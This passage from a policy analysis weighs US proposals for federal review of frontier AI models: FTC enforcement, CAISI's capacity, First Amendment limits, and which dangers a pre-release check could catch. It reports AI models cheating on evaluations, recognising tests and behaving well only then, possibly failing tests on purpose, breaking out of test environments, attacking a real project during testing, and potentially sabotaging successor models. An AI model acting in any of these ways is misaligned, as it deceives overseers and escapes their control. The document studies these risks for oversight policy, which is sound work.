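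This avoids the problem of intent in the federal hacking law, because a regulator that accuses a company of carelessness does not have to prove what an agent or its operators intended. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC has opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. He adds that it could enforce the commitments companies signed at the White House in September. A company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers.

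The FTC is a weak substitute for a reviewer. Section 5 of the FTC Act covers practices that are likely to cause substantial injury, so the agency does not always have to wait for a victim, but it has no routine way to examine a model before release. It also usually can't fine a company for a first violation. A Supreme Court decision removed its main route to winning money for consumers in court, and Cantwell has introduced a bill to restore it, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has long been skeptical of applying consumer law to advanced AI before anyone has shown harm.

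Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the subcommittees that Congress should require companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber abilities before release. Companies would also have to report serious incidents and give independent evaluators enough access to check that safeguards work. Beyer and Jacobs, both Democrats, and Maloy, a Republican, had published a related outline, the SAFE AI Act, in November. It would require companies to publish and enforce safety plans and to disclose how far they have automated their research, with civil penalties for violations.

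Another witness, Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, said the government would miss many attacks on private companies until it put a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents into effect. His example supports Plummer's view that the government lacks information, but the four-year delay also fits Burlison's complaint about slow regulation. Congress could reduce that problem by writing a lasting duty into law, such as a duty to give evaluators access, and letting an agency update the tests.

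At least two gaps in the law answer Burlison's question. The first is the intent requirement in the hacking law, which Congress could fix without any model review. The second is that no federal law generally requires developers to let outsiders examine a model before release. This second gap matters most for disasters that no lawsuit could remedy. Even Chilson was open to a clear duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks if regulators found that current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophes.

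Existing law is therefore a stronger objection to proposals for policing ordinary products than to proposals for early access for national security. If the FTC's investigation and the California lawsuit against OpenAI lead to quick rulings that developers must pay for careless tests, the case for new rules on cyber incidents will be weaker. Those rulings would provide very little evidence about whether lawsuits could prevent a pandemic.

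### Who could afford to comply?

Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He thinks that if Congress does write new laws, it should not listen only to incumbents about how they would like to be regulated. As Altman told senators in 2023, a large company can handle rules that a smaller one cannot. Such rules may lead startups to give up on competing at the frontier, which would leave the public dependent on a few companies.

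Congress could reject the antitrust exemption and still require testing, as Hawley wants. Whether testing would keep out competitors depends mostly on which companies a law covers.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty starts at 10^26 training operations. If a chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training the smallest covered model would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Newer chips will lower that cost. The bill's heavier duties apply only to companies that meet revenue tests and have spent at least $1 billion or $10 billion on AI over three years. Nobody knows what the audits will cost, so the compliance costs in this table are invented and meant to be on the high side.

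| Duty in the FRONTIER Act | Smallest developer affected, by AI spending | Assumed cost of complying | Share of that spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on each model | $140 million for one training run | $1 million per model | 0.7% |
| Safety plan and yearly audit | About $333 million a year | $5 million a year | 1.5% |
| Licensed verification organization | About $3.3 billion a year | $20 million a year | 0.6% |

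The audit would have to cost several times as much to keep a company from competing. The thresholds also exempt almost every startup, because few train models anywhere near that size.

For a newcomer, waiting is a bigger problem than paperwork. Google can keep earning advertising revenue while officials examine its new model, but a company with one product, no revenue and expenses of $30 million a month would spend $45 million during a 45-day review. Warner's July bill defined frontier models by their abilities, so it could have covered such a company. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a computing threshold but no exemption for low revenue and no deadline for officials. A shortage of auditors under Cantwell's framework could also hurt newcomers if auditors served their largest clients first.

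A federal law could lower some costs by replacing different state rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post on Cantwell's proposal, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it preempts state law. Adding federal reviews to existing state audits would give companies the least relief. The concern about small companies is therefore partly an argument for preemption, which the advocacy groups oppose.

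The cost argument is weak against a law with high thresholds and short deadlines, but much stronger against a licensing system that covers every company with a large model. The first audits could show how strong it is if companies had to publish what they paid and how long they waited. A drop in new companies training frontier models would also be a warning sign, although chip prices could cause the same decline.

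### Can the government do the job?

A reviewer that doesn't understand the models it reviews may approve a dangerous one or delay a safe one. CAISI, which gets about $10 million a year, had only 20 to 30 full-time employees in April 2026, according to Mahmood. Even Canada and Singapore had committed more money to their institutes. Two administration documents alone had given CAISI at least 21 tasks.

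Mahmood still saw a role for government, and wanted Congress to consider giving CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year and a clearer mission. Even $100 million is less than a large developer might spend on a single training run.

CAISI's 25 employees could probably handle some reviews. If five companies each submitted four models a year and each review took 30 days, fewer than two reviews would be under way at once, on average. CAISI could then put about 15 people on each, but only if its staff did no other work. Releases also tend to cluster, so the busiest weeks would be much harder to staff.

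CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 is evidence that a small office can be useful. The staff chose their tests, some of them private, before seeing the results, and found a gap four times as large as the company's own numbers implied. But measuring what a model can do is easier than finding out whether it would deceive its operators, and a developer is more likely to cooperate with a test than with an order that stops a release.

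### Could officials abuse the power?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this fear hard to dismiss. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage or spying.

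The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

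Any developer that hosts its own models can influence them, so officials could make the same argument about Anthropic's competitors. An administration that also controlled releases could offer a company quick approval in exchange for dropping its limits on military use. It could also take longer to review models from companies it disliked. Guariglia raised a related danger in June, that security agencies might hoard the flaws they found with a model.

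Rejecting a review law would not remove the risk, because the Pentagon acted without one, as did the Commerce Department when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models in June. A law could make such actions harder by requiring written reasons, deadlines and a right to go to court, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders. The Anthropic cases suggest that courts offer some protection, but not reliably.

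Relying on the FTC has a similar problem. Trump fired the Democratic commissioners in 2025, and by April 2026 only two of the five seats were filled (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*). The FTC (2026) then proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws that conflict with it by requiring companies to alter their models' output. The Electronic Privacy Information Center called this an attempt to bypass the legislative process (EPIC, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute was more sympathetic to the FTC's concern about state laws but urged restraint about the agency's own authority.

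Review is easiest to abuse when officials can block a model, especially under licensing, where they can punish a company simply by not issuing a license. Early access without a veto gives officials less power over a release, though a company that depends on government contracts may still treat their advice as an order. Private auditors are less exposed to political pressure but more exposed to pressure from the companies that pay them.

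Public records would help show whether reviewers are fair. Outsiders could compare how long each company waited and what officials asked for, and check whether a recent quarrel with the administration affected how a company was treated. They cannot do that with the current voluntary framework, because the White House has kept it private.

### Would a release permit restrict speech?

The First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. It protects a chatbot's users, though the chatbot has no rights of its own. At a September 2026 panel organized by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, compared a language model to a video camera, since both are tools for speech. He said that people have a right to receive information even when its author has no First Amendment rights. Americans may read Aristotle, for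 example. The government also can't get around press freedom by specially taxing paper and ink.

Barthold added that developers make expressive choices too. They decide whether a model has a sense of humor and how strongly it disagrees with a user who seems to be wrong. Officials who could reject a model might use that power to change the opinions it expresses.

He was mainly discussing chatbots, but a release permit raises the more specific problem of prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before anyone can hear it. American courts are especially hostile to such orders. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that ruling so the case could be reheard, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding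 precedent. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Releasing an open-weight model most resembles publishing, because the developer puts a file online for other people to download, study and build on. A company that keeps the parameters private and sells access looks more like a service provider. A rule on internal use would be even less like a ban on publishing, since the company has not tried to publish anything.

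Defenders of regulation have two main replies. The first is that much of what a model does is not speech. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the panel that some of the design work developers do is expressive, but a lot of it is not. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court agreed that computer code can be speech, but found that the order was aimed at what the program did. Congress could similarly say it was regulating a model's ability to break into computers, regardless of the opinions the model expressed.

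This argument works better for hacking than for biology. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network has taken an action, but a chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen has provided information, so a rule against the chatbot's explanation is harder to describe as unrelated to content.

The other reply is that even protected speech has limits, as Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. Preventing mass deaths is about as strong a reason as a government can have, but officials would still need to show that a less restrictive rule would not work.

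Whether a permit system survived in court would depend heavily on its details. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a film censor had to decide quickly, take the matter to court and prove that the film was unprotected. If judges applied that standard to AI, a license with no deadline would be at serious risk of being struck down, and the open-ended waits in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Cantwell's framework might be too. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are safer because the developer can demand a hearing, but the developer, rather than the government, has to bring any court challenge.

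Early access without a veto would avoid most of this problem if the waiting period were short and fixed. A duty to publish a safety plan also compels speech, but courts usually allow requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that would have made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to publish test results would probably be easier to defend than one that made a developer give opinions on contested political subjects.

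The Supreme Court has not decided whether releasing a model counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. A challenge to a mandatory review law would settle more than that case did, especially if it involved an open-weight model.

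## Would a check before public release catch the dangers described?

Even if a review law survived in court, the review could come too late to prevent some harms. Criminals and terrorists need access to a model before they can misuse it, so a check before public release could catch a model that would help them with hacking or biological weapons. But it would not prevent harm that a model causes before release, while its developer is training, testing or using it.

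### When each danger arises

The table below matches the main dangers that witnesses and lawmakers have raised to the stage at which harm could begin.

| Danger | When harm could begin | Would a check just before public release come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards a model for cheating or deceiving people | Training | Only if the model does no harm first and the final tests reveal the problem |
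| Agents break out of a test | Internal testing | No |
| A model sabotages company systems or the next model | Internal use | No |
| Automated research gets ahead of human supervision | Internal use | No |
| Someone steals a model's parameters | Any time from training onward | No |
| Outsiders use a model for hacking or biological weapons | Limited release or public release | Yes, if it also comes before any limited release |
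| A chatbot encourages a child to self-harm | Public release, and again after updates | Yes, for the version tested |
| Employers or police use AI unfairly | After release | Mostly no, because the harm depends on the use |
| Others copy a model or remove its safeguards | After release | It can delay the copying but not prevent it |

A rule tied to public release would not have applied when Anthropic first gave Mythos to roughly 50 companies instead of the public. The June 2026 order handles limited release better, because its 30 days of government access come before trusted partners get the model.

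The Hugging Face break-in happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the models involved were unreleased. Even a fairly long review before release would have started too late to catch it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so Warner's 45-day rule would have required it to give officials that model by July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

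Moving government tests earlier would not necessarily have helped, since Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. Such tests need a secure environment, whoever runs them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes new precautions of this type. The company's frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These precautions address a break-out much more directly than a rule about release would.

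### What a test can find

Testing is a good way to show that a model can do something dangerous. In April 2026 the UK institute reported that the first Mythos model had completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take a person about 20 hours. No earlier model had completed it. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the test did not establish that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

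When a model fails a test, the result is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. Kimi K3, for instance, achieved no full exploits in July's tests but could still attack weakly defended networks.

Government testers also examine safeguards. In the fall of 2025 CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. By December 2025 the UK institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but doing so was getting harder. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Requiring perfect safeguards would block every release, so a reviewer has to decide how much resistance is enough.

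Some faults turn up only after release. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. CAISI had early access to the agent but found the flaws while testing the released product. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In early guidance, the UK AI Security Institute recommended testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including after a developer adds tools such as web search. A one-time check would miss dangers introduced by a later update.

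OpenAI's Astra is the clearest public example of a check that found a danger before release. Two days before releasing the model, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had suspected this earlier and gathered more evidence. Its own rules required stronger safeguards after the finding. But OpenAI set the threshold and judged the evidence itself, and no federal law would have stopped it from releasing Astra without those safeguards.

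### Why a reassuring result is worth less

Tests of what a model can do are getting harder to score. On June 26, METR (2026) published an evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation was meant to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated, by exploiting faults in the test or breaking a task's rules, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

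The estimate depended enormously on how METR treated the cheating:

- about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure
- about 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR did not consider any of these numbers reliable. It concluded from other evidence, including results OpenAI shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

It is even harder to test how a model will behave when nobody is checking. A model with evaluation awareness can tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026) points out that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in tests and act differently afterward. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that signs of awareness rose from 1–2% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% with an experimental model. These were different models, so the figures don't establish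 a steady rate of growth. More worrying, covert misbehavior increased when researchers reduced the models' awareness, so some good behavior in tests seems to depend on the model recognizing the test.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR said a traditional test before release can't determine whether this has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A government reviewer who sees only that a finished model passed its tests therefore can't tell whether training fixed the misbehavior or taught the model to hide it.

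If a model recognizes that it is being tested, that weakens tests for loss of control more than tests for hacking or biology. A completed attack on a simulated network is evidence of hacking ability whether or not the model recognized the test. But a model could fail such a test on purpose, so reassuring results about hacking and biology are not completely reliable either.

Some of the difficulty comes from testers' limited time and access rather than from deceptive models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers got days instead of weeks, and that many shared a single connection with strict limits on use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said evaluators depended on companies' goodwill and so had to "stay on their good side". *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also says that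 CAISI, METR and Apollo lack the time and access they need. A law could fix much of this by guaranteeing a minimum testing period and sufficient access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Hobbhahn recommended to senators that independent evaluators work inside companies throughout development. His organization, Apollo Research, had given a reason the day before in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Many dangers depend on a company's model and on its procedures, including whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning. A tester who receives only the finished model can't see those procedures.

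Earlier versions of a model may also reveal scheming that the final version hides. Apollo Research explains that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is competent at acting covertly and its reasoning is hard to read. A version from halfway through training might not meet both conditions. But scheming could also be undetectable at every stage, and embedded evaluators would then miss it too.

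Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September 2026. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had started work with access much like an employee's. They have company laptops and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, although those examiners have legal authority and METR's staff are there by Anthropic's consent.

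OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms at the two companies differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto a report but can redact certain categories of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, over four months | It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the facts independently |
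| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

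In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program and approved of the choice of assessors, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise.

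The restriction on Transluce matters most here because the public will learn only about released models, even though the July break-in involved unreleased ones. Transluce's staff will see at least one internal model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce may still disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused.

Anthropic's more generous terms also left outsiders with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report on Anthropic since METR's team moved in, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This is sensible, since publishing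 ways to speed up AI research could make the danger worse, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the report. Congress could ask for a classified or confidential version, which an agency with technical staff could examine on the public's behalf.

Funding is another unsolved problem. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce isn't accepting any for its pilot. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. For each company, that averages at least $200 million a year, about 20 times CAISI's budget. The money could pay for far more testing than CAISI can afford, but Accenture would have a large business relationship with the company it was evaluating.

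### Safety cases and incident reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes models harder to predict.

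A safety case makes the developer explain why it thinks its precautions will work. It can apply before training continues or staff begin using a model, so it could catch dangers that a release check misses. But the developer writes the argument, and evidence from alignment tests gets weaker as models learn to recognize the tests. Unless an outside reviewer can reject the argument, the document might do little more than record the company's confidence.

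Incident reporting can help at any stage, but only after something has gone wrong. It might have made a difference in 2026 if OpenAI had told outside specialists about the unauthorized message board its staff noticed in May. The specialists would have had several weeks to investigate before the break-in. They might have missed the board's significance, as OpenAI's staff did, but they would have had less reason than the staff to hurry the evaluations back into service.

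The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish what caused serious incidents, including whether a particular training run reinforced the misbehavior. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. A deadline such as the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours therefore leaves enough time for a first alert but not for an explanation.

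### Models that never leave the company

A rule tied to release has no effect on a model the developer never releases. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some people thought the companies should stop training new models. Her sources are unnamed, so it is hard to judge how many employees share these views.

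Keeping a model internal protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it leaves the model with the people trying to build a stronger one. Hobbhahn (2026) wrote in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. If such a model were sabotaging its successors, the damage could spread without any public release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

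Warner's 45-day rule would never apply to a model used only inside the company. The rule could even give a company a reason not to release a troubling model, since the company could still profit from the model's research. The FRONTIER Act's risk summaries and emergency orders also cover internal use.

Congress could also require a review when a company's employees first start using a model, or require reviews on a regular schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a voluntary trial of scheduled reviews. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when companies released models.

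The objection about China is stronger against rules on internal use because, unlike a delay to public release, restricting internal use would slow the research itself. Periodic inspections avoid most of that slowdown because the company can keep working, but they also leave the model running while evaluators look for problems.

### Open-weight models

Timing matters most for open-weight models. Because nobody can recall the copies, the developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before release.

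A reviewer would also need to test more than the model as released, because users can remove the safeguards, train the model further on a specialized subject or connect it to new tools. The reviewer should therefore assume that the safeguards will fail and make a reasonable attempt to find out what further training would add. The reviewer still couldn't anticipate every later change, which is an argument for giving open models a wider margin of safety than closed ones.

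American law can't require a check before release from the Chinese developers who make most of the strongest open-weight models, so outsiders have to test those models after release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team that METR carried out with no company involvement. Defenders can learn from such tests what attackers can now do, but the tests don't take that ability away from anyone.

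Early access to American closed models could give defenders more warning. If Chinese open-weight models are three to eight months behind, an ability that officials find in a closed American model will probably be freely available within a year. Defenders could use that time to fix software, though the low share of Mythos's finds that had been fixed by June suggests that many flaws would remain. For biology, governments could use the time to tighten checks on DNA orders.

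### What each form of review could reach

No form of review covers every danger in the testimony. The table assumes competent reviewers, which CAISI's small staff makes a generous assumption.

| Form | Dangers it could reach | Dangers it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Any that the plan covers, if the company follows it | Those the company overlooks or leaves out |
| Independent testing just before release | Help with hacking or biological weapons; unsafe chatbots | Break-outs in earlier tests and harm from internal use |
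| Early access for government | Help with hacking or biological weapons, with time for defenders to prepare | A known danger that the developer decides to release anyway |
| Power to block a model | The same misuse, and internal use if the law extends that far | Any danger that nobody has noticed |
| License to release | Misuse by outsiders and unsafe chatbots | Models that stay inside the company |
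| License to train | Potentially dangers at every stage | Abilities that nobody predicted from earlier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Problems in training, testing and internal use | Deception that leaves no readable evidence |
| Incident reporting | Repeats of a known failure, at any stage | A disaster with no earlier warning |

Giving officials the power to block a release, in addition to early access, would help most when a developer wants to release a model despite an alarming result. Neither early access nor the power to block would have prevented the July break-in unless officials had been watching the evaluations, which is closer to the job of an embedded evaluator.

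A license to train is the earliest check, but it would depend partly on tests of the developer's previous model. Those test results would be misleading if that model had behaved well only because it recognized the tests.
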